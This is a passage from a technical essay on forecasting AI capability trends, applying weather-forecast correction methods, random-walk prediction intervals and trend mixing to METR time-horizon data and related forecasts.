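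More training data also helped considerably at longer lead times. For average temperature 6 to 10 days ahead, the best method improved on the long-run frequencies by 8.1% with one year of training data and by 14.7% with 25 years. For precipitation, every method trained on one year did worse than the long-run frequencies. Long lead times leave few independent cases to train on. Wilks and Hamill point out that a month of training contains barely four independent cases of an 8-to-14-day average. Similarly, a three-year record of AI models contains only three one-year-ahead forecasts that do not overlap.

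These results are compatible. The 25 years of data came from one unchanging model and from the same season as the forecast, so the old errors resembled the new ones. A 62-day window in spring reaches back into winter, which is why Gneiting and colleagues wanted to add data from earlier years. AI progress has no recurring seasons, and nobody can rerun 2019 with the methods of 2026 to see how a forecast would have gone.

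### When the system changes

Lang, Lerch and colleagues (2020), in *Remember the past*, tested what happens when old data come from a system that has since changed. They corrected temperature forecasts at 15 stations in central Europe, 12 to 72 hours ahead, and compared four training schemes:

- a sliding window of the latest 40 days;
- the same window, but with each day's fit starting from the previous day's coefficients and taking only one step towards the new optimum;
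- the latest 40 days plus the 81 days around the same date in each earlier year;
- a single fit to four years of data, with coefficients that vary smoothly over the calendar year.

The plain sliding window produced coefficients that fluctuated from week to week. Both schemes that used several years of data were steadier and improved the CRPS by about 3 to 5%. Taking one step a day helped slightly in the plains and foothills but made forecasts worse in the mountains.

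In March 2016 the European centre that supplied the forecasts increased the resolution of its model, which changed the model's terrain heights. The multi-year schemes ktheir advantage in the plains and foothills even in the two years after the change. At the alpine stations the advantage disappeared, then returned in a later test whose training data included years before and after the change. Lang and colleagues conclude that steadier estimates usually matter more than fast adaptation, though they note that other changes might turn out differently. They consider the sliding window good enough when less than a year of data is available.

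Their conclusion only partly applies to AI. A change in the terrain map shifts temperature errors by a roughly fixed amount, but if the growth rate of time horizons changes, a forecast based on the old rate gets further off every month. Shortening the doubling time from 196 to 131 days adds 0.92 doublings a year, which exceeds the standard deviation of Cotra's forecast. AI forecasters therefore have more reason than weather forecasters to drop old data, but they have much less data left when they do.

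### Seven months, four months or three

The table shows METR's doubling times on its old and new task suites, with resampling ranges where METR gives them. The last two columns start from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and apply the newer doubling time.

| Models released since | Old suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | One year ahead | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 18 hours | 64 hours |
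| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 33 hours | 229 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 83 hours | about 1,400 hours |

After one year, the fit from 2023 gives a horizon 1.9 times as long as the fit from 2019. After two years, the horizon is 3.6 times as long with the fit from 2023 and 22 times as long with the fit from 2024, both relative to the fit from 2019. The 2019 fit's doubling time of 196 days hardly depends on the suite because METR kept the oldest models' scores instead of retesting them. The newer windows are more sensitive to the suite. Switching to the new suite raised the estimated number of doublings per year since 2023 by about a quarter, although the models had not changed.

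Estimates from short windows are also unstable over time. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. By January 2026, METR's fit to all models since 2024 gave a doubling time of 109 days on the old suite, below both single-year figures. Some of the difference may come from method, but five months of new models can clearly change a two-year fit substantially.

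Cotra faced this choice in January 2026. The long trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours because the recent trend might be faster. METR published the 131-day doubling time two weeks later. Extending that trend from the release of Opus 4.5 to the end of 2026 gives about 40 hours, which was Cotra's 80th percentile. On a logarithmic scale, Cotra's median is about a quarter of the way from the long trend's value to the recent trend's.

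The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, published about a year after Opus 4.5, gives a rough check. It put the time horizons of recent models at around a working week, or 40 hours. Growth from 4 hours 49 minutes to 40 hours in a year means a doubling time of about 120 days, which is closest to the fit from 2023. But METR could not tell whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, which would mean doubling times of 104 and 139 days respectively. The new measurements also come from a different suite. The check is strong evidence against a doubling time of 196 days and weaker evidence against 89 days.

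The pace may have changed again since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's own research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the figure. Public time horizons do not show that the pace has doubled, but they may not track broader measures of capability. A forecaster writing in December 2026 should still give some weight to the possibility that even a window starting in 2024 is out of date.

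### The AI Futures Project's revision

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI will automate AI research, shortened its estimates of the current doubling time. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's median estimate fell from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland's fell from 5.5 to 4.5. They attributed the change to the faster trend in METR's new suite, newly tested models that had continued the fast trend that began in 2024, and their own reexamination of the existing data.

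The two forecasters' revision was almost the same size as the change in METR's estimate when it switched task suites. METR's fitted doubling time from 2023 onward was 5.4 months on the old suite and 4.3 months on the new one. Much of the revision could therefore reflect better measurement of models that already existed. METR's measurement of the newest model added, Claude Opus 4.6, was too imprecise to show much about the trend by itself.

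The revision moved the project's forecasts for an "Automated Coder" much earlier. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The doubling time was only part of the cause, because Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon that such a system would need from three years to one. That change alone brings the date forward by about six months if the time horizon doubles every four months.

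### Whether growth is exponential

Forecasters also have to choose which curve to fit to the data in the window. METR fitted three curves to the time horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. METR rejects a logistic curve, which levels off, because growth in horizons has shown no sign of slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

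On the newer data the choice is less clear. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted ability and its growth together, using a standard model from educational testing. For an AI model $i$ with ability $\theta_i$ and a task $j$ with difficulty $b_j$,

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}},$$

where $a_j$ measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the human time, plus a random amount for each task. That random amount turned out to be large: a task one standard deviation harder than others of its length was as hard as a typical task 4.7 times longer. Ability follows a curve over release dates, plus a random amount for each model.

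Moss tried four curves for ability. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, and a quadratic to faster-than-exponential growth. A power law allows growth faster or slower than exponential, and an S-curve puts a ceiling on ability. All four fitted almost equally well: their Brier scores were nearly identical, and their estimated log scores on left-out data, summed over the whole dataset, differed by at most about six points. Their forecasts differed far more. The table gives the mean date, with a 95% interval, at which the 50% horizon reaches one month and 125 years. The S-curve almost never reaches either horizon.

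| Curve for ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |

For a task length of 125 years, the straight line's interval begins a year and a half after the quadratic's mean date. Someone who fitted only the straight line would publish a 95% interval that excludes the quadratic's central forecast, even though the data support both curves equally. Each interval in the table assumes that its curve is right. Moss adds that even under that assumption the intervals are all too narrow, because the analysis treats the human task times as exact.

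The similar scores are weaker evidence than they look. The analysis estimates a separate ability for each AI model, largely from its many attempts at other tasks, so leaving out one result hardly tests the curve over time. Leaving out the latest models entirely and predicting their results from the earlier ones would be a stronger test, but with so few models it could not separate the curves decisively either. Moss did find that the data gave no support to slower-than-exponential growth. Fitting a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date was uninformative, because the estimated date barely moved from Moss's initial assumption.

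A researcher at METR replied that the data go back to 2019 and that the more sharply bending curves would probably fit the early years badly, which would leave the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law. Moss refitted all four curves to the merged old and new scores. They still scored within about three points of one another, but models older than Claude 3.5 Sonnet added a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well. Moss thinks a line with a break around OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, would look better than one straight line, but did not fit one. Moss prefers to forecast from the newer data alone.

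A forecaster who picks the break date by looking at the chart has to widen the interval to allow for that choice. Any noisy series contains some start date after which the points rise steeply by chance, and a fit that begins there understates the uncertainty. One remedy is to treat the break date as unknown, fit the line for each plausible date and combine the results.

Another reply, from a statistician who does some work with METR and had built a similar Bayesian model, concerned the level of the trend at 80% success. The statistician agreed with Moss's definition of the 80% horizon, which averages over easy and hard tasks of the same length, but found horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models, while Moss had found them about a tenth as long as METR's. The likely reason is that Moss's analysis counts the noise in guessed human times as real variation in difficulty. This hardly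 affects the doubling time, but it does affect forecast dates. In Moss's straight-line forecast, averaging over all tasks instead of using a typical one delays the one-month horizon at 80% success from February 2029 to October 2030.

A curve in the chart doesn't necessarily mean that AI research is speeding up or slowing down. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's underlying ability without converting it to human time, and after rescaling, their estimates were almost identical to METR's log horizons. If difficulty rises unusually slowly with task length over some range of longer tasks, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, true horizons could grow quickly through that range while ability improves at the same pace as before.

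### Mixing trends by weight

A forecaster who cannot tell which window or curve is right can use several. Each trend $k$ gives a predictive distribution $f_k$ with mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$, and the forecaster assigns it a weight $w_k$, with the weights adding to 1. The mixture is

$$f(y) = \sum_k w_k f_k(y), \qquad \bar\mu = \sum_k w_k\mu_k,$$

and its variance has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k\sigma_k^2}_{\text{average variance within trends}} + \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{variance between trends}}.$$

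For example, suppose METR's 196-day and 131-day trends have equal weights and each has a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings. One year ahead, the trends predict 18 and 33 hours, which are 0.92 doublings apart. The variance within trends is $0.8^2 = 0.64$, and the variance between them is $(0.92/2)^2 = 0.21$. The total is 0.85, so the standard deviation rises from 0.80 to 0.92 doublings. The median is about 24 hours, and the central 90% interval runs from 8 to 69 hours.

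Two years ahead, the trends are 1.85 doublings apart, and the variance between them has grown fourfold to 0.85. Even if the spread within each trend stayed at 0.8 doublings (in practice it also grows with the forecast horizon), the mixture's standard deviation would be 1.22 doublings. The slow trend alone gives a 90% interval of 26 to 159 hours, and the fast trend alone gives 92 to 571 hours. Neither interval contains the other trend's median. The mixture's 90% interval is 31 to 467 hours.

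Averaging the two growth rates and issuing one forecast with a standard deviation of 0.8 would give the same median but omit the variance between the trends, making the interval about a third too narrow at two years.

The spread depends less on the exact weights than on which trends are included. For two trends, the variance between them is $w(1-w)$ times the squared distance between them, where $w$ is the weight on one trend. Moving the fast trend's weight from a half to a quarter lowers the two-year standard deviation only from 1.22 to 1.13 doublings, though it also lowers the centre of the forecast by about a quarter. Adding the 89-day trend and weighting all three equally raises the standard deviation to 2.0 doublings.

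With enough outcomes, a forecaster can use the data to choose how much weight to give older observations. *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (2026) tested this on electricity data that included a lockdown. Its method gives observations steadily less weight as they age, instead of dropping them at the edge of a window. It makes forecasts with several rates of decline and combines them, relying more on whichever rate has recently predicted best. The best rate was much faster during the lockdown than in the periods around it. The combined forecast had a lower error in all four periods than the other adaptive methods tested.

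That approach needs frequent outcomes, and AI forecasters get only a few new record-holders a year. Turning fit scores into weights doesn't solve the problem either, because the usual formula wrongly treats thousands of attempts as independent evidence about the trend. It makes weights proportional to the exponential of the summed log score, so Moss's six-point difference would become odds of about 400 to 1. Until more models appear, the weights are mostly judgement. If forecasters publish them with the interval, readers can substitute their own.

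## Widening the interval with distance into the future

The example that mixed two trends kept the spread within each trend at 0.8 doublings, both one and two years ahead. How fast that spread should grow depends on why earlier models deviated from the trend. If a model beat the trend because of a lucky measurement, the next one will probably fall back towards it. But if its developers found a better way to train, the next one will start from the higher level.

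### Two models of the noise

Let $y_t$ be the base-2 logarithm of the time horizon at step $t$, so that one unit is one doubling. A forecaster who assumes scatter around a fixed trend line writes

$$y_t = a + \mu t + e_t,$$

where the deviations $e_t$ are independent, so a model above the line tells us nothing about the next one. A forecaster who assumes a random walk with drift writes

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t.$$

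Here each step adds the average growth $\mu$, called the drift, and a shock $n_t$ that remains in every later value.

The two assumptions give similar medians because both extend the same average growth. The medians differ mainly because one forecast starts from the line and the other from the latest observation. The intervals, however, depend differently on distance. If the line is known, the error of a forecast $\tau$ steps ahead is a single deviation from the line, with the same variance at any distance. The error of a random-walk forecast is the sum of $\tau$ shocks, so even with a known drift its variance is $\tau K^2$, where $K$ is the standard deviation of one shock. *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals of Deterministic Trend Models*, a teaching note, derives both results and adds that most economists expect outcomes to fall outside the constant-width intervals too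 often, especially at long distances. In a textbook example, *Stochastic and deterministic trends*, both methods estimate that visitor numbers grow by 0.17 million a year, but the intervals are much wider when shocks accumulate.

In *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, Clements and Hendry (2000) simulated series of 100 observations growing by 2.5% a step to see what happens when a forecaster picks the wrong model. When they fitted a straight line to a random walk, the usual formula gave the growth rate a standard error of 0.043 percentage points, but the estimates actually varied by 0.515, twelve times as much. When they fitted a random walk to scatter around a line, the standard error was about ten times too large.

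Using the wrong noise model affects the medians much less. The formulas imply that fitting a line to a random walk raises the mean squared error by only about a quarter when the forecast horizon is as long as the data series. Accurate medians are therefore poor evidence that the forecaster has the right noise model. Statistical tests don't help much either. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) judged most of their series, which were often only 15 or 20 years long, much too short for the standard test.

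For AI, the choice has to rest mostly on how the deviations arise. Developers keep a better training method once they have it, which favours the random walk. Measuring time horizons can also produce lasting shocks, because models that pass quickly through the flat stretch Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes do not fall back into it. But errors in measuring one model do not carry over to its successor. A sensible starting point is a random walk with an adjustment for measurement error.

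### Deriving the width

Farmer and Lafond start from the random walk above, with independent normal shocks. The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last $m$ growth rates, which is the same as dividing the total growth over the training window by $m$:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{y_t - y_{t-m}}{m}.$$

The forecast for $\tau$ steps ahead is $y_t + \hat\mu\tau$, and its error is

$$\mathcal{E} = \tau(\mu - \hat\mu) + \sum_{i=1}^{\tau} n_{t+i}.$$

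An average of $m$ independent growth rates has variance $K^2/m$, and the forecast multiplies the error in that average by $\tau$. This contributes $\tau^2K^2/m$ to the variance. The future shocks contribute $\tau K^2$. Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\mathcal{E}) = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

The two contributions are equal when $\tau = m$, that is, when the forecast horizon is as long as the data window. At longer horizons, uncertainty about the drift contributes more than future shocks. With a three-year window, this is already true of a four-year forecast.

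The forecaster doesn't know $K$ either, and has to estimate it from the same growth rates:

$$\hat K^2 = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(g_i - \hat\mu)^2,$$

where $g_1,\dots,g_m$ are the growth rates. Dividing a normal error by an estimated standard deviation gives a Student $t$ distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal:

$$\frac{\mathcal{E}}{\hat K\sqrt{\tau + \tau^2/m}} \sim t_{m-1}.$$

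The subscript is the number of degrees of freedom, which is four when there are five growth rates. A 90% interval then extends 2.13 estimated standard deviations either way, instead of the normal distribution's 1.64, because five growth rates sometimes agree closely by luck, which makes $\hat K$ too small. A forecaster who pools variances across several series can estimate $K$ more precisely and use a multiplier closer to 1.64.

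Under a random walk, measuring more models within the same window barely improves the drift estimate, because $\hat\mu$ depends only on the window's first and last values. Halving the window multiplies the standard error of the annual growth rate by 1.4. This is less than the factor of 2.8 for scatter around a fixed line, but the forecaster can't offset the increase by measuring more models.

Forecasting software does not always account for uncertainty in the drift. According to R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow*, the `Arima` function in a widely used R forecasting package ignored this uncertainty, while the package's `rwf` function included it. Two forecasters with the same data and model could therefore publish different intervals without knowing why.

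### An example with five growth rates

Suppose a series of time horizons grew by 1.0, 1.6, 0.9, 2.0 and 1.5 doublings in five successive half-years and now stands at 4 hours. These numbers are invented. Their mean is 1.4 doublings and their standard deviation is 0.453. One year ahead is two steps, so

$$2.13 \times 0.453 \times \sqrt{2 + \tfrac{4}{5}} \approx 1.6 \text{ doublings},$$

and the 90% interval is a factor of about 3.1 either way. Two years ahead it is a factor of 6.0. A forecaster who treated the drift and $K$ as known would get factors of 2.1 and 2.8.

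The table also includes a least-squares line fitted to the same six values, with the usual allowance for uncertainty in the line.

| Method | One year ahead (90% interval) | Two years ahead (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk, full formula | 28 hours (9 to 85) | 194 hours (32 to 1,170) |
| Random walk, drift and $K$ treated as known | 28 hours (13 to 58) | 194 hours (69 to 545) |
| Scatter around a fixed line | 25 hours (12 to 49) | 174 hours (74 to 407) |

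The fixed line and the random walk have medians within 15% of each other at both distances. At two years, though, the top of the random walk's interval is 36 times the bottom, compared with 5.5 times for the fixed line.

The middle row omits the drift error and the $t$ correction, and both matter. One year ahead, adding only the drift error would widen the factor from 2.1 to 2.4, and adding only the $t$ correction would widen it to 2.6. Two years ahead, either addition would widen it from 2.8 to about 4. The effects multiply on the logarithmic scale, so correcting only one omission still leaves the interval much too narrow.

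### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

The formula is of little use unless technologies behave like random walks. Farmer and Lafond tested it on the costs of products including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and beer. They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount, which excluded nuclear electricity. They judged significance over each full series, so the selection used information that a forecaster at the time would not have had, and it probably made progress look somewhat more dependable than it was.

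For each technology, they went back to every possible year, estimated the drift and $K$ from the five annual growth rates up to that year, and forecast every later year in the data up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by $\hat K$ to put volatile and steady technologies on the same scale, so the errors could be pooled. The forecasts are far from independent because they overlap heavily. The authors therefore simulated many artificial datasets of the same shape to see how large a mismatch chance alone would produce.

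The errors grew with distance roughly in proportion to $\tau + \tau^2/m$, as the formula predicts. But the actual squared errors were about twice the predicted ones. Farmer and Lafond attributed the gap to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. They replaced the independent shocks with

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \mu + v_t + \theta v_{t-1},$$

in which a fraction $\theta$ of each year's shock is repeated the next year. Write $A$ for the earlier factor, $\tau + \tau^2/m$. If the forecaster still uses the simple average growth rate, the error variance becomes

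$$K^2\,\frac{(1+\theta)^2A - 2\theta\,(1 + A/m)}{1+\theta^2},$$

which is the earlier $K^2A$ when $\theta$ is zero.

With $\theta = 0.63$ for every technology, the predicted errors closely matched the actual ones from 3 to 20 years ahead and were slightly too small at one and two years. The distribution of the errors was also close to the predicted $t$ distribution.

The authors chose 0.63 to match the size of the errors, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. When they estimated $\theta$ directly from the individual series, the average was only about 0.25, which their tests rejected as too low. Some of the extra error must therefore have another source, perhaps growth rates that changed partway through. The fitted $\theta$ is best treated as a general allowance for whatever the simple random walk leaves out. The better evidence for the method is that one value worked across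 many forecast distances and very different technologies.

In the hindcasts, errors kept falling as the window lengthened from 4 to 16 growth rates, much as they would if each technology's growth rate never changed. This favours long windows for industrial costs, but it is weaker evidence for using them on time horizons, whose trend seems to have steepened around 2024.

Even a long record leaves wide intervals. Farmer and Lafond fitted a model to 33 years of annual changes in solar panel prices, which fell by about 10% a year over that period. They still gave a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013.

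AI progress may be noisier than the invented example suggests. Across the 53 technologies, those that improved faster also improved more erratically, and the standard deviation of annual growth was typically about as large as the average growth rate. In the example, annual growth is 2.8 doublings with a standard deviation of 0.64, less than a quarter of the growth rate. Time horizons grow more than twice as fast as anything in that dataset, so it is uncertain whether the relationship extends to them. Still, a forecaster who finds very steady growth in five AI observations has reason to suspect that the steadiness is due to luck.

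### Forecasting from experience instead of the date

A variable closer to the cause of progress might give narrower intervals. For manufactured goods, the usual candidate is experience, measured as the total number of units ever produced. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) repeated the hindcasts with this variable in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, using 51 of the 53 technologies and again windows of five growth rates. They assumed that changes in log cost are proportional to changes in log experience.

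If $X_i$ is the growth of log experience in year $i$ and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the remaining shocks, the error variance is

$$\sigma^2\left(\tau + \frac{\left(\sum_{\text{future}} X_i\right)^2}{\sum_{\text{past}} X_i^2}\right).$$

When experience grows at a constant rate, this reduces to the earlier $\tau + \tau^2/m$. The second term is smaller if past growth was uneven, because observing how cost responds in both fast and slow years gives more information about the relationship between cost and experience.

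In practice, the experience forecasts were only slightly better than forecasts from the date alone, and the two usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts. Lafond and colleagues explain that a running total smooths out fluctuations in annual production, so experience rises almost steadily over time. Their hindcasts also used the true future production, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

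The same reasoning applies to forecasts of AI from training compute. While compute grows at a steady rate, it can add little predictive information beyond the release date, and using it adds the uncertainty of future compute to the forecast. If that growth rate changes and compute does drive progress, a forecast based on compute could account for the change, which a forecast based on the date would miss.

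### What measurement error changes

The random-walk formula treats every observed value as exact. If each measurement has an independent error with standard deviation $s$, each observed growth rate contains two of these errors. The variance of the observed growth rates is then $K^2 + 2s^2$, where $K$ is now the standard deviation of the true shocks alone. An overestimate raises one growth rate and lowers the next, which makes successive observed growth rates negatively correlated.

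For a forecast of the next published figure, the correct error variance is

$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right) + 2s^2\left(1 + \frac{\tau}{m} + \frac{\tau^2}{m^2}\right).$$

The measurement part is what Clements and Hendry derived for a random-walk forecast of a series that actually scatters around a line. It grows slowly with distance because measurement errors do not accumulate. A forecaster who puts the variance of the observed growth rates into the random-walk formula treats measurement errors as if they accumulated.

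In the example, a measurement error of 0.25 doublings would account for 0.125 of the observed variance of 0.205. With the multiplier kept at 2.13, correcting for this error would shrink the 90% interval from a factor of 3.1 to 2.6 one year ahead, and from 6.0 to 4.0 two years ahead. The correlation between successive growth rates is about −0.5, the value pure measurement error would produce, but with only five growth rates this could easily arise by chance. Farmer and Lafond's correction has the opposite effect, widening the interval to account for positive autocorrelation. With so few AI observations, a forecaster cannot tell which effect is larger.

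METR's published error bars don't determine $s$. An error bar of a factor of 2 either way, typical of its older measurements, implies an $s$ of about 0.5 doublings. If errors of that size were independent, they would give growth rates a standard deviation of at least 0.7, which is more than all the variation in the example. But the part of the error that all models share cancels when the forecaster subtracts one log horizon from the next, so subtracting the full published error from the observed variance would remove too much.

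The newest measurement needs extra care because the forecast starts from it. If it is one doubling too high, a drift estimated from five growth rates will also be too high, by 0.2 doublings a step. The forecast will then be too high by 1.4 doublings (a factor of 2.6) one year ahead and 1.8 doublings (a factor of 3.5) two years ahead. When the latest error bar is much wider than the older ones, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6, the interval may need to be wider than the random-walk formula gives, even though measurement error of constant size would make it narrower.

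### A three-year forecast: 17 weeks by October 2028

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. From 2023 onward, the score of the best models rose by 0.55 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The authors then converted scores to time horizons by fitting a line to models that METR had also measured:

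$$\text{time horizon in minutes} = e^{3.69C - 4.58},$$

where $C$ is the capability score. Extending the trend for three years, they forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These are calendar weeks of 168 hours, so 17 of them equal about 71 working weeks.

Both ends of that range can be reproduced from the uncertainty in the slope alone. GPT-5, the best model in the data, scored 2.65. Three years at 0.45 a year would bring the score to 4.00, which the formula converts to 2.6 weeks. Three years at 0.67 a year would bring it to 4.66, or 30 weeks. The range therefore reflects uncertainty in the fitted line and does not allow for future shocks, errors in the starting score or errors in the conversion.

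The published median of 17 weeks doesn't come from the same calculation. Three years at 0.55 would raise the score from 2.65 to 4.30, or about 8 weeks. Reaching 17 weeks takes a score of 4.5, although the paper's text gives about 4.4. This explains why the median is so close to the top of its range, at more than six times the lower limit and more than half the upper limit.

A range based only on the slope is also far too narrow for near-term forecasts. One month ahead, the same method would give a 95% range of about 3% either way, even though METR's measurements of existing models are often uncertain by a factor of 2.

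The conversion also adds a large uncertainty. It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, but it was fitted to models with horizons of a few hours at most. GPT-5's score converts to about 3 hours, so forecasting a horizon of 17 weeks means extrapolating to about 900 times that length. If the 3.69 in the formula were 10% smaller and GPT-5's horizon stayed the same, the central estimate for 2028 would fall by almost half.

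The range also assumes that the trend since 2023 continues unchanged, but other results from Ho and colleagues cast doubt on this. When they allowed one break in the trend, they found growth of 0.35 a year before April 2024 and 0.69 after it. Growth at 0.69 would lead to about 37 weeks by October 2028, above the top of the range. When they included the sparser data from before 2023, they found growth of 0.42 a year, which would lead to less than 2 weeks, below the bottom of the range. The break is uncertain, since their method also found one in 38% of simulated datasets that had none. Ho and colleagues call the forecast naive and warn that the trend could change, but their 95% range doesn't account for this.

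Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a rough estimate of how much future shocks would widen the interval. The data cover about two and a half years of frontier models and the forecast is for three years ahead, so under a random walk the drift error would make up a little over half of the total variance. If the published uncertainty in the slope is right, adding the shocks widens the 95% range from a factor of 3.4 in either direction to a factor of about 5.2. A range centred on 8 weeks would then run from about 1.5 to 41 weeks, before any allowance for the conversion or a change in the trend.

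## Deciding how many corrections the data can support

A forecaster with a record of past forecasts and outcomes can use the errors to correct the next forecast. If earlier forecasts were typically half a doubling too low, the forecaster can add half a doubling to the next one. But the forecaster has to estimate every correction from the same few outcomes, and estimating too many corrections makes the forecast worse and its interval too narrow.

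### The standard correction model

The method that Gneiting and colleagues used for air pressure is called ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), and it has become a standard correction in weather forecasting. With $m$ input forecasts, $X_1$ to $X_m$, the corrected forecast is the normal distribution

$$N\big(a + b_1X_1 + \dots + b_mX_m,\; c + dS^2\big),$$

where $S^2$, the variance of the inputs, measures how much they disagree.

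The constant $a$ corrects a steady bias, and each weight $b_i$ sets how much one input counts. If the weights sum to less than 1, the combined forecast moves less than the inputs do. In the spread, $c$ is the minimum variance and $d$ turns disagreement into extra variance. That makes $m+3$ parameters, with $m+1$ for the centre and two for the spread.

A shorter version replaces the separate inputs with their mean. It has four parameters however many inputs there are, or three if the forecaster also sets $d$ to zero.

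### From air pressure to time horizons

An AI forecaster might combine four forecasts of the time horizon at some date: an extension of METR's benchmark trend, a projection from training compute, the median of a group of experts, and a conversion from a capability index. With four inputs, the full model has seven parameters.

Suppose the four forecasts are 33, 18, 24 and 40 hours (invented numbers). Their mean on a scale of doublings corresponds to about 27 hours, and $S^2$ is 0.26. If $c$ is 0.5 and $d$ is 1, the standard deviation is 0.87 doublings and the 90% interval is a factor of 2.7 either way. If the forecasts were twice as far apart on that scale, the factor would be 4.1.

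One feature of the weather model carries over badly. At Hope Airport the final weights added up to 0.87, and a constant of 130 millibars made up for the missing 13% of a pressure of roughly 1,000. The correction therefore pulled each forecast slightly towards the usual pressure, which is reasonable because pressure keeps returning to it. Time horizons have no usual level to return to. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025), in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*, split the error of a weighted combination into two parts:

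$$\text{error} = y\Big(\sum_i b_i - 1\Big) + \sum_i b_i e_i,$$

where $y$ is the outcome and $e_i$ is the error of input $i$. If the weights add up to 0.9, the first part grows whenever $y$ grows. A constant can cancel it at the average of the training data but not afterwards. With the horizon growing by nearly three doublings a year, the forecast would fall behind by almost 0.3 doublings a year. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 prevents this and leaves one parameter fewer to fit.

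Fitting the weights requires a record of all four forecasts as they stood on the same past dates. They can't be reconstructed from today's trend lines, because those lines already use the outcomes. For forecasts one year ahead, a three-year record gives only three separate outcomes. Five coefficients for the centre could match those exactly, leaving no errors from which to estimate the spread. For forecasts three months ahead, the same record gives twelve outcomes, which is a fairly large number for AI.

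### Whether disagreement predicts error

The parameter $d$ is useful only if the inputs disagree more when the forecast error will be larger. In the weather data for January to June 2000, the correlation between $S^2$ and the squared error of the ensemble mean was 0.33 for individual forecasts and 0.52 for daily averages across the region. In the 40-day training window for the Hope Airport forecast, it was only 0.11, so the fit put $d$ near zero. The relationship can fail to show up even in thousands of readings if they come from a few weeks of weather.

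By the usual approximation, a forecaster needs about 70 independent outcomes for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.33. At four outcomes a year, that takes more than 17 years. If twelve outcomes showed a correlation of 0.33, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.3 to 0.76. Pooling forecasts of several benchmarks would speed this up, if disagreement means the same thing for all of them. The amount of disagreement also has to vary between forecasts, or the forecaster cannot estimate $c$ and $d$ separately.

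The relationship may not be strong for AI, because the inputs can agree with one another and all be wrong. Experts look at METR's chart, and the conversion from a capability index to a time horizon also uses METR's measurements. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed three groups, whose medians for the same year-end horizon ranged from 3 to 3.5 hours. An interval based on that disagreement alone would extend about 14% either way, which is far too narrow for a quantity METR often measures only to within a factor of 2. Leaving out $c$ would therefore be much worse than leaving out $d$.

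Wilks and Hamill tested versions with and without disagreement on short and long records. The table shows how much each version improved on the long-run frequencies when forecasting average temperature 8 to 14 days ahead. The one-year record used 91 days around the calendar date, or about 13 separate weeks.

| Method | One year of data | 25 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression on the ensemble mean, constant spread | −1.1% | 7.6% |
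| The same, with spread depending on disagreement | −1.4% | 7.7% |
| Logistic regression on the ensemble mean | −8.9% | 7.4% |
| The same, with a term for disagreement | −32.2% | 2.1% |

Adding $d$ to the linear model made almost no difference with either record. Adding one term to the logistic model, which has to fit a separate curve for each temperature threshold, made it much worse on the short record. The effect of an extra parameter therefore depends on the model, and a forecaster cannot assume that adding one is harmless.

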